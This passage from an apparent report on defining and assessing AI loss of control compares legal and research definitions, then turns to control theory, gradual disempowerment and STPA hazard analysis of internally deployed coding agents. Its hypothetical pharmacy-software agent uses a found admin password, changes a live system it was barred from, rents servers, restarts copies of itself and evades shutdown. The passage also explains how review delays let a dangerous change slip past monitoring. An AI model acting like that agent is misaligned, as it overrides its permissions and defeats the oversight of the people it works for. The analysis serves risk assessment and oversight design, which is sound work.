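Stix and colleagues also distinguish definitions that refer to control from those that refer to oversight. A security team that watches an agent on a live screen but cannot stop it has oversight without control. The reverse is true of a manager who has a working off switch for an agent that nobody watches. Somani and colleagues partly combine the two by requiring oversight that adequately constrains the system, so watching alone would not meet their definition.

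The definitions are least clear about passive loss, of which the manager with the unused switch is the typical case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes people "passively ceding control", but it also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Passive loss should therefore count only when that path is gone, for instance because nobody remains who could do the work without the system. Whether the European wording covers passive loss depends on whether people still have an ability they have stopped using. The Senate bill covers only what the system does, so it excludes neglect.

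Some definitions require no harm, while others require an injured person. A consensus statement from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Stix and colleagues quote, limits the term to systems "posing catastrophic and existential risks". In the Senate bill, only the seventh behaviour mentions harm. A developer's lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" shows Congress meant all seven to be harmful, but on the more natural reading, a system that breaks a rule without causing harm still qualifies under the second behaviour.

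### One coding agent, four endings

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. A company runs the software hospital pharmacies use to order medicines. It uses a coding agent built on a model above California's computing threshold. The agent is allowed to change a test copy of the software but not the live system. While fixing a slow report, it finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to alter the live system, and rents extra servers on the company's account to finish sooner. The case could then end in four ways.

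- **Stopped in 40 minutes.** An engineer sees an alert, cancels the password and restores the software from a backup.
- **Contained after a week.** The agent has spread its work across many servers, and whenever staff close one, another restarts it. The company takes its ordering system offline and rebuilds it at a cost of $60 million. Hospitals order by telephone, and no patient comes to harm.
- **Never stopped.** The company rebuilds its system, but copies of the agent go on running on servers that nobody can trace. They use stolen computing time and do little else.
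- **Unsupervised for a year.** The agent's work is good and the staff trust it, so nobody reads its logs. It goes on using the password and makes hundreds of changes that nobody approved. Any engineer could switch it off in a minute.

| Definition | Stopped in 40 minutes | Contained after a week | Never stopped | Unsupervised for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Depends on whether $60 million is "extremely costly" | Yes | No |
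| Singapore Consensus 2025 | No | Doubtful, since staff did find a way back | Yes, if the agent ranks as advanced | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, if the agent ranks as advanced | Only if the company can no longer do without the agent |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Unlikely, since oversight worked | Yes, if the result could have been catastrophic | Yes, if the result could be catastrophic | Yes, if the result could have been catastrophic |
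| EU Code of Practice | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European entry for the 40-minute case may look surprising. Stix and colleagues say that a user whose agent cheats on a test, or deletes a database against instructions, has arguably been unable to "reliably direct" it, even if the agent is easy to shut down. But the code defines a risk, not an event, so a developer could also treat the case as evidence of the risk without conceding that control was lost.

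The state laws exclude even the agent that nobody ever stops, because it injures no one. If the engineer stops the agent within 40 minutes, but a change it made to a dosage label has already hurt a patient, the incident may fall under California's law, while under the international report it is still an ordinary malfunction. Neither definition is therefore simply broader than the other. California's depends on whether someone is hurt and the international report's on whether control can be regained, so each covers events that the other leaves out.

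Any test based on recovery also requires a forecast from whoever has to declare an emergency during the incident. In the week-long case, the team cannot know on the third day whether it will regain control on the seventh or never. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* requires a particularly hard forecast, because it bases its response scheme on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". An organisation can avoid this difficulty by setting a provisional rule in advance, for example that it will treat an agent as out of control once two separate attempts to stop it have failed.

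### What a developer would have to report

California's reporting duty falls on the developer, the company that trained the model. The pharmacy software company has no duty under this law, although the state must also give members of the public a way to report incidents. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

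The developer would not have to report a loss of control under any of the four endings. The missing definition would matter if a hospital ran out of a medicine during the week-long outage and a patient was harmed as a result. The developer could argue that nobody had lost control because staff regained it. The state could answer that nobody was able to shut the agent down for seven days. The text doesn't settle which of them is right.

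Other parts of the law could apply without a physical injury. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and contributing to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Sixty million dollars is far below that threshold, and a fall in the company's share price would not count toward it, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

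Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that lies only to the pharmacy company appears to fall outside the provision, because the company is a customer, not the developer.

Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident in the law that can occur before anyone is harmed. The other three require death, injury or damage from a catastrophe that has already occurred. The 24-hour rule therefore gives less warning, because an agent out of control in a hospital's systems must usually hurt someone before the event counts as a critical safety incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from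 models they use internally, but those summaries would not cover an agent working inside a customer's company.

The year without supervision also goes unreported, because the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and nobody is looking for one. Reporting laws that depend on discovery are therefore poorly suited to passive loss of control, however low they set the threshold of harm.

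New York allows less time. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports the 72-hour limit. The Senate bill contains no duty to report incidents, but it would require developers of the largest models to take part in federal testing and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the European code includes guidance on both assessing risk and reporting serious incidents. A developer in Europe should therefore check separately whether an event falls under the definition of the risk and whether it qualifies as a serious incident.

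### Broad and narrow definitions

A broad definition helps analysts notice early cases. Under the Senate bill, the pharmacy company's 40-minute incident would be recorded as a loss-of-control scenario, and an analyst who saw thirty such records in a month would have good reason to worry about the next incident.

But the same definition also counts trivial disobedience. The bill would have the Department of Energy collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes every loss-of-control scenario and every attempt at one. Since all current systems sometimes disobey instructions, the likelihood would be close to 100% for each of them and would not help anyone compare two models. The department could avoid this problem by counting the seven behaviours separately, so that disobeyed instructions would not obscure more informative figures,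 such as the rate of subverted shutdowns.

Broad definitions also affect research. Stix and colleagues collected scenarios from the literature and accepted any that could reasonably fall under at least one of four official definitions, including the Senate bill's, so the most permissive definition determined which scenarios were included.

The international definition reserves the term for events that would justify an emergency response, which helps planners decide when to alert ministers, but it may leave assessors with nothing to count. According to its source, current systems cannot yet bring about such a scenario. An assessor who looks only for completed cases will therefore record zero every year until the first one, when regaining control may already be impossible. Those zeros would look reassuring but provide almost no information about the risk.

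To avoid both false alarms and missed signs, Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control in place of a single boundary.

Another solution is to keep the narrow term for the outcome and name its precursors separately. The 2026 Singapore Consensus does roughly this. It counts an event as loss of control only if there is "no clear path" back, but its executive summary describes "control-undermining" capabilities and behaviours as early warnings that already make safety testing harder. People could then record the agent's use of a stolen password as a precursor without claiming that the company had lost control. This approach is compatible with the conclusion of Uuk and colleagues, who find loss of control only weakly plausible on the evidence but consider that enough to justify continued monitoring of its components.

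New York's earlier text offered a useful middle course for reporting rules. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as autonomous behaviour or a failure of safeguards. An event could qualify before anyone was hurt, but trivial disobedience would not have. The test left more to a developer's judgement than California's does, and the companies first applying it would have had an interest in reporting little. New York dropped it in favour of California's approach, but an organisation can still adopt it for its own internal rules, preferably with examples.

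The choice of definition also determines who is responsible for the risk. Uuk and colleagues point out that the Korea AI Safety Institute's mandate includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Of the twelve company safety frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates, only those of xAI and the South Korean firm Naver list loss of control by name. Several others cover parts of it under headings such as autonomy, misalignment or self-replication, so a search for the phrase would miss them.

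### Questions to settle in writing

An assessor can start from any of these definitions, as long as the written assessment fills the gaps the definition leaves. The sample answers below are ones the pharmacy software company might give.

1. **What is the system?** It may be the model, the agent with its tools and passwords, or several agents working together. *The coding agent, including any copy it makes and any server it rents.*
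2. **Whose control matters?** The developer may be able to cut off a model that its customer cannot stop. *Ours and the developer's. If only the developer can stop the agent, we have lost control and will record that.*
3. **Does an unused ability to intervene count?** This decides how the assessment treats passive loss. *Only if someone has tested it within the past three months.*
4. **How hard must recovery be?** "Extremely costly" needs a figure, a period and a party who bears the cost. *More than 24 hours, or more than $5 million in costs to us and the hospitals together.*
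5. **Who decides during the event, and on what evidence?** *The head of security, after two failed attempts to stop the agent, without waiting to learn whether a third will work.*
6. **How much harm does the definition require?** If it requires any, the assessment should record near misses elsewhere. *None. We grade harm separately.*
7. **Does it matter whether a person intended the result?** Someone may have told the agent to resist shutdown or released it deliberately. *No, but we record the cause.*
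8. **What are the lesser events called, and who hears of them?** *"Control-undermining behaviour". The security team reviews each case within a week and informs the developer.*
9. **Which legal definitions also apply?** An event that falls short of the organisation's own definition may still be reportable. *We notify the developer of any injury within a day, because its reporting period may be as short as 24 hours.*

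## Stating what it means to be in control

The official definitions of loss of control differ over how hard it must be to regain control, but few explain what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell object that even people who write at length about losing control do not first define it. They worry that the field may be trying to solve an undefined problem.

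They also think that most writers look at control too narrowly. RAND's definition, for example, concerns whether people can constrain an AI system, whereas people ultimately care about food, friendship and services that work. Writers often imply that if people lost control of AI, they would lose control of these things too, but it is not always clear how the first loss would lead to the second.

The European code's list of the abilities people would lose is a usable account of control over a machine. But it does not cover losing control to AI, as when a ministry's officials are afraid to switch off an obedient system.

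### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. Someone who wins the lottery did not control the result, because they won by chance. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever anyone does. The definition sets no figure for "plausibly" or "reliably". An engineer may want a machine to run 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller may only want to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

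Engineering definitions of control usually take the goal as given. A thermostat holds an office at 20 degrees because someone chose that temperature. If the thermostat also chose the temperature, the staff might be comfortable, but on this definition they would not be in control of the heating.

Whoever sets the goal is the "entity", and whatever the entity uses to achieve it is the "system". A delivery company is an entity whose system consists of its trucks, drivers and pay rules. Each driver is also an entity, with their own goals and a smaller system consisting of a truck and a route. An AI program that sorts X-rays is part of a hospital's system, but an AI agent that shows enough goal-directed behaviour can count as an entity, whether or not it is conscious.

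### Goals that nobody can change

An entity needs four things to be in control. The first is the ability to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament, for example, cannot set goals. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport may lose the whole holiday by insisting on the original route and flight instead of taking another road or booking a later flight.

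AI can make goals hard to change. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system built for one purpose may be unable to afford another, and a system that runs on a blockchain may be impossible to turn off. Chin and colleagues also describe how trying to regain control can make matters worse. In their hypothetical example, a government finds that its AI border monitoring makes too many errors and sends troops to the border while engineers repair it. The neighbouring state takes this for aggression, and a fault that engineers could have fixed may lead to war, mainly because the government changed its goal too drastically.

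### A control loop that works

The second requirement is a control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Each step can fail while the others work. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 before it crashed in 2009. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software did not classify her correctly or predict her path. A doctor can choose the right antibiotic and still fail if it arrives too late.

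The Uber software ran the control loop itself, but AI can also cause trouble where people are supposed to check its work. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler with a "Tank Day" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took the slogan, allegedly written by a generative AI tool, as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some of them signed off without opening the attachments. Someone then added the slogan without submitting it for approval, so the people in the company's control loop never reviewed it.

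### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller needs both a working feedback loop and enough ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), stated this as a law in 1956, using "variety" to mean the number of different states or actions that something can take.

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and should rest at 0. One of eight possible disturbances pushes it forward by 0 to 7 steps. The operator sees how far the dial has moved and can either leave it alone or turn it back four steps. The best policy is to leave it after a push of 0 to 3 steps and turn it back after a push of 4 to 7, so the dial ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3.

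No policy can reduce these four outcomes to three. With only two responses to eight disturbances, the operator must use the same response against at least four of them. Four different pushes met with the same response leave the dial in four different places. In general, with D kinds of disturbance and R responses, there are at least D divided by R distinct outcomes. Measured in binary logarithms, three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves two bits of outcome. The operator would need all eight possible responses to bring the dial back to 0 every time.

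The bound rests on several assumptions:

- **Different disturbances stay different.** If the operator makes the same response to two disturbances, the outcomes must differ. A physical stop at position 3 would break this assumption, because every push of three steps or more would end there. There would be four outcomes even if the operator did nothing.
- **The operator knows what happened.** The bound describes the best case. Someone who cannot tell the pushes apart and always makes the same response will get all eight outcomes.
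- **The lists are complete.** The operator picks one response per disturbance. If responses can be combined, each combination counts as another response, and if a new kind of disturbance appears, D goes up.
- **Only the number of outcomes matters.** The law ignores how likely or how harmful each one is. If positions 0 to 3 are all acceptable, two responses are plenty.

The first assumption has a practical use, because limiting what an agent can affect can do the same job as giving its overseers more options. A test environment with no outside connection works like the stop on the dial. An agent may try to reach a hundred different websites, but every attempt fails in the same way, so its overseers do not need a hundred responses.

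Chin and colleagues use the law more loosely. They count a heater's power and the length of a fire hose as variety, although Ashby counted only distinct possibilities. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, it had to call on the French and Italians. Although it had aircraft, it effectively had no responses available at that hour.

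AI can reduce the range of responses available to people and companies. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which participants practised with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had an assistant. The payments firm Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service later deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire people. With the assistant, the firm could handle more routine questions, but it had lost some of its ability to deal with everything else.

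AI can also add disturbances. For example, faking evidence for a court now takes little effort, but checking it still takes a lot, so a court that could easily investigate one suspicious recording may be unable to investigate a thousand.

### Goals that work against each other

The last requirement is that the goals of the parts should sufficiently support the goals of the whole where they affect each other. A delivery driver can learn the guitar at weekends without affecting the company. If the driver steals parcels, the company is no longer in control, although the driver still is. Two entities at the same level can also interfere with each other's goals. Two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that reacted to each other's prices until a book about flies cost more than $23 million, which neither seller could have wanted.

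An AI system can do damage even when its goal resembles the intended one. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's policy, presumably because it was optimising for seeming helpful. Tighter rules could help, but they limit what a system can do when something unexpected happens. A coding agent that needs approval for every change is easier to control but may be useless in an emergency when no one is available to give approval.

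The four requirements overlap. Chin and colleagues note that the Challenger space shuttle was lost because a rubber seal could not cope with the cold, which is a lack of variety. But NASA was also pursuing frequent launches at the expense of safe ones, which is a conflict of goals. Two assessors could reasonably classify the same accident differently, and their choice would affect the remedy, because a better seal would not have reduced the pressure to launch.

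### Whose control, and over which goal

Chin and colleagues treat control as always belonging to someone and concerning some goal. They write it as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of g if it has at least one system available for which the function returns "yes". An entity can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one goal is part of the other.

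The Titanic shows why it matters to state what being in control means. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but five flooded and it sank. Its captain lost the ship and his life, while some passengers still reached America, though late and without their luggage.

The same analysis applies to the pharmacy software company with the runaway coding agent. During the week-long outage, the company loses control of its service, but patients still get their medicines. In the case where nobody ever stops the agent, the company has its service back, but the owners of the affected servers have lost control of some of their equipment. An assessor who records only that "control was lost", or only that the hospitals were fine, will miss these differences.

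People can also lose control without an AI system gaining any. In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent called Kiro reportedly deleted and rewrote the environment of a cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The outage can be explained without assuming that the agent sought power over Amazon's customers. A larger disruption could happen in the same way. By one estimate, three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a shared fault could leave thousands of firms unable to do their work at once without giving anyone more control.

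### Gradual disempowerment

Most of these failures are sudden enough for someone to notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power. It is the fullest account of passive loss of control across a whole society.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why these institutions serve people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because institutions need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI can do nearly all of this work, both kinds of influence weaken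 together.

For more than a century, about 60 per cent of economic output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. People earn wages, and how they spend them guides what businesses produce. If most of the income goes to the owners of AI systems, or to the systems themselves, businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. The competition that leads firms to drop human reviewers also contributes to this shift.

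Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly come to resemble "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens because they get most of their income from sources such as oil. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need to keep its population educated and cooperative, and automated police would not refuse an order. In culture, destructive ideologies have so far needed living people to spread them, which has limited the damage. AI systems could keep such an ideology going after it had ruined its human followers.

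Using one institution to correct another can make people more dependent on the second. If the state taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their wages, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the remedy for the economy makes it more important that the government stays on people's side just as its reasons for doing so weaken.

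They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI companies can outbid them for land and energy. Early prosperity would not rule out absolute disempowerment. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

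Almost every check in an ordinary safety assessment could miss this kind of loss of control, because it can happen without any AI system breaking an authorised constraint. Elections would still take place, but they would no longer influence a government that could manage without its voters. In terms of the control loop, people would still sense and decide, but their interventions would have less and less effect.

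The argument is more convincing about the incentives, which firms and governments already face, than about how much those incentives will change society. The rentier comparison is suggestive, but Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so established institutions can resist the incentive. The claim that the loss would be permanent also depends on AI replacing people in almost every important role. If armies, power stations or courts still needed many people, those people could refuse to cooperate, as they have in the past.

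*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash or a political backlash could interrupt this process, but because the change is slow, a backlash might equally come only after people have lost the means to make it effective.

### Is the category too wide?

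Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, is common and very old. People miss trains, companies damage goods and governments lose elections. The definition covers both the Air Canada discount and an agent that nobody can switch off, and a register that lists them side by side would do little to help a risk manager decide what to do first.

They argue that nobody can prevent every failure of control, so what matters is whether people can recover. They borrow an idea from the mathematics of stability, in which a ball nudged in a bowl rolls back towards the bottom but one nudged off the top of a hill keeps going. A good organisation similarly keeps small failures from growing, and it can still reset its goals after a large one.

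That advice is sensible, but it reintroduces the recovery test that the international report already uses. The broad definition is therefore more useful for finding out why control failed than for deciding which events count as loss of control. A risk manager can use the four requirements to examine an incident and reserve the narrower term for failures that people cannot correct.

The definition can also make people seem in control because they have lowered their expectations, a problem that matters most in the gradual case. Suppose a population gives up hope of influencing its government and asks only for comfort and entertainment, which AI systems reliably provide. It sets attainable goals and achieves them, so it seems to be in control. Chin and colleagues can reply that these smaller goals no longer serve people's higher goals and ideals. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture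 shapes what people value, and a culture run largely by AI could change those ideals too. An assessor would have to compare people's present goals with their earlier ones and decide which should count.

### Whether people had control, and whether they should

Some philosophers, including Lee (2021) as reported by Chin and colleagues, argue that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Watson and Brezovec (2025) go further and treat control over politics and other social systems as a fantasy, because outsiders can disturb such a system but not command it. They recommend "attunement", or working with a system's own logic.

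Chin and colleagues think this last disagreement is partly about words. A shepherd can bring the flock home without directing every sheep, and a company that offers its drivers a bonus influences them without driving the vehicles itself. Lee's objection is harder to dismiss for particular machines. A company that could revoke an agent's password last month but cannot today has plainly lost a means of control. If a developer releases an agent that nobody was ever able to stop, "loss" is the wrong word, although the danger may be just as great. An assessment can avoid the problem by stating what people were initially able to do about the system.

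Nyholm (2022) asks whether control over AI is always desirable. Control can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile, and its value depends on what is being controlled. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery, so some kinds of control over AI might also be wrong. Vacek (2023) replies that people should want limited but considerable control. Nyholm's comparison is strongest if some AI systems resemble people in morally important ways, and it gives little reason to let an ordinary coding agent keep a stolen password. Chin and colleagues take no firm side, because their definition does not require people to control AI systems as long as people can still achieve what they care about. This definition is compatible with Nyholm's concern, but a society could meet it while depending entirely on AI systems it could not stop.

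## Finding hazards in the whole organisation

A company can say exactly what it wants to control and still overlook ways it might fail. Testing the AI model will uncover some of these, such as a tendency to make false reports, but it won't show whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts at night or whether that person has the authority to act.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for hazards in the organisation around the model. They applied three methods from safety engineering to an AI developer whose own staff use a coding agent, an arrangement known as internal deployment. This setting is sensitive because the agent may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test AI models.

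For this setting they define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes "within the time window required" to prevent serious harm. The definition covers only one kind of workplace, but it is wider than most in one respect, because it counts a correction that works too late as a failure.

The developer is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from public documents, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as current laws and research on monitoring AI agents. They gave it the safeguards those sources describe: automated monitoring with some human audits, human review before the agent's code enters the shared codebase, restricted environments for at least some agents, and channels for reporting incidents. They then looked for what could go wrong despite these safeguards.

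### Methods built around broken parts

Safety engineers already have well-tested ways of finding hazards. Carlucci and colleagues considered five of them and set them all aside.

| Method | What the analyst does | Reason for setting it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | Starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it | Traces harm to failed parts and needs a clear triggering event |
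| Event tree analysis | Starts from a triggering event and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works | Same |
| Bow-tie analysis | Draws an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the barriers against each | Same |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Takes a process one section at a time and considers how each could depart from its design, for example through too much flow or too little | Needs well-defined steps with a clear purpose, and suits adversarial behaviour poorly |
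| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Lists each component, the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure | Can miss risks that arise from the way components interact |

They also rejected quantitative modelling, because nobody has an agreed way to break loss of control into steps that can carry probabilities.

Suppose a monitoring program flags a dangerous change and a reviewer reads the alert within half an hour, as the company's rules require, but the release software, also working as designed, sends the change to customers in ten minutes. An analyst using methods that look for broken parts would find none. Gradual losses of control are even harder to analyse with these methods, since there may be no single event at which to start or end the diagram.

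The argument is sound, but it doesn't justify abandoning the older methods. Carlucci and colleagues support their choice by citing *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). Koessler and Schuett object that fault and event trees reduce complicated causes to a straight line of yes-or-no events, but they think variations of these trees could be very useful. They recommend bow-tie analysis to AI companies because it is simple and concentrates on controls. They endorse System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the main method Carlucci and colleagues chose, less strongly.

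Koessler and Schuett also left out techniques for assessing hardware and for ensuring that people perform routine tasks reliably. They advised companies to reconsider the hardware techniques if one AI system was used to keep another in check, and the human reliability techniques if employees had to oversee a dangerous system. Developers now use AI models to monitor their coding agents, and staff review what the monitors flag, so both conditions are at least close to being met. A developer would therefore do well to check its monitoring software for component failures as well as study the whole organisation.

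### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

The engineer Nancy Leveson offers a different account of accidents, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In her model, an accident happens when control loops fail to keep a system's behaviour within certain constraints, whether or not any part has broken. For example, the access controls on a database may work perfectly, but they won't keep an AI agent out if company policy gives it the password.

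STAMP adds detail to the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Every controller has a process model, which is its beliefs about the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which is how it chooses what to do. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent, and controllers can control other controllers. For example, a regulator constrains a company, which constrains its engineers, who constrain the agent. Safety is a property of the whole system, so testing each part separately can't establish it.

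*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* leaves open whether this approach would apply to AGI or superintelligence, which people may be unable to control. But it suggests that trying to draw an effective control structure for such a system might show designers that none exists, and that they therefore should not build it.

### From a loss to a late stop command

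System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure for applying Leveson's theory. It has four steps, and one example from the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues shows how they connect.

The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable. For the developer, these include stolen intellectual property, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. The loss most specific to internal deployment is the loss of human control over the company's own code and infrastructure. The list leaves out harm to the public because the analysis covers only the company. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this appears to understate the stakes, and a government assessor would start from a different list.

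Next come the hazards that could lead to those losses. There are eight:

- The AI system has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adopts the system's work without an effective independent check.
- Important monitoring data pass only through automated filters before they reach a person.
- The safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use.
- The system receives a task beyond what anyone has validated it for.
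- The system works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
- The system influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that people use to judge it.
- The company depends on the system in ways that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

The fourth hazard, H-4, could arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose the company replaces an agent that writes short pieces of code with one that works alone all day. The safety team still meets each morning to go through the alerts, but the agent can now do much more between meetings.

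Analysts turn each hazard into constraints by stating its opposite. For H-4, the safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. If they fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If the shortfall has already led to harm, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the damage and keep the model off until someone has validated new safeguards. These constraints closely resemble the three verbs in IST's definition of loss of control: prevent, constrain and revert.

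The second step is to draw the control structure. Here the safety and security team is at the top, followed by the software engineer, the agent and the codebase. Commands run down this chain and feedback runs back up. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The safety team can also stop the agent, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent has two roles, since people control it while it controls the code.

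In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. For the safety team's stop command, the first three are failing to stop an agent that produces harmful output, stopping one that is working normally, and stopping a harmful one after the damage is done. The fourth does not apply, because stopping an agent is a single act. Unnecessary stops may do harm because staff who have seen several false alarms may be slower to give or obey the next command.

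The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. Carlucci and colleagues connect the late stop with four general scenarios:

- The safety team recognises the danger at once but has to wait for approval.
- The alert exists but is delayed or lost on its way to the team.
- The alert arrives among so many routine ones that nobody notices it in time.
- The team gives the command, but automated systems have already passed on the agent's output.

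Each scenario needs a different remedy. Letting the engineer on duty act alone would solve the first, but would not fix a lost alert. A faster monitoring program would not help a team waiting for a director to answer the telephone. The main practical advantage of STPA over a register that only lists "late shutdown" as a risk is that it separates these scenarios.

The results depend heavily on judgement about where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which hazards a bad command could cause. For example, the analysis links the late stop to excess permissions, unchecked output and mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard of a system that works faster than its overseers. That seems the most obvious connection, and other analysts would probably have included it. Carlucci and colleagues say that different people would plausibly arrive at different control structures and hazards.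 In their view, the method is useful because it makes such choices visible, so that readers can dispute them.

They also used a language model to generate candidate scenarios for every unsafe command, about 250 in all. After checking these, they had another copy of the model group them into 35 general types. They warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and that the list may be incomplete.

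### How quickly people have to act

A stop command is late only in comparison with the harm it should prevent. The comparison can be written as a condition:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible*

Each of these times starts from an actual event, and the total on the left is measured from when the agent takes the dangerous action. Carlucci and colleagues state their constraint less precisely. They require the delay in oversight to be shorter than the system's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. But their definition of loss of control refers to a time window, which is the right thing to compare the delay with.

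At the composite developer, a person reviews cases flagged by the monitoring software after a delay of about 30 minutes. The figure comes from OpenAI's description of how it monitors its internal coding agents. But the 30 minutes begin when the interaction with the agent ends, and some agents work for hours or even a day at a time.

Suppose an agent works for two hours and makes a dangerous change after 20 minutes. The session runs for another 100 minutes and is reviewed 30 minutes after it ends, so detection takes 130 minutes. If the safety team then needs 15 minutes to decide what to do and five minutes to stop the agent and block the change, the full response takes 150 minutes. If the harm becomes irreversible an hour after the change, the company is 90 minutes too late.

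If the agent instead makes the same change five minutes before the session ends, detection takes 35 minutes and the whole response takes 55, which leaves five minutes to spare. The staff and software are the same as in the earlier case, where the response failed, so the outcome depends on when the agent makes the change.

With these figures, the condition holds only if fewer than ten minutes of the session remain when the change occurs. Even if the company removed the 30-minute delay by reviewing every case as soon as the session ended, the limit would rise only to 40 minutes. Hiring more reviewers would therefore help much less than monitoring the agent while it works.

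The calculation is optimistic in several ways. It assumes that the monitoring software flags the change. If it doesn't, detection could take months. The 30 minutes is a rough figure, and an assessor needs to know how long the slowest cases take, including those on a Sunday night. A company that declares an emergency after two failed attempts to stop an agent also has to count the time spent on both.

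However, the condition matters only for actions that get past earlier safeguards. The composite developer blocks some risky actions automatically and has people review code before it enters the shared codebase, so those cases don't depend on someone responding quickly enough.

A company can also delay the harm by slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the reviewers catch up, as Carlucci and colleagues propose. Tested backups also give the company more time to respond. The pharmacy software company that stopped its agent in 40 minutes was quick enough mainly because it had a backup, but 40 minutes would have been far too long for a patient who had already taken the wrong dose.

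Assessors therefore have to apply the condition separately to each kind of harm. Some harms leave almost no time to respond. For instance, nobody can reliably recover confidential data once they have left the company, so the company has to prevent the transfer.

### Why control loops fail

The late stop is one symptom of a failing control loop, and the causes can lie anywhere in the loop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published in December 2025, groups causes by the part of the loop where they arise, so that an assessor can use them as prompts.

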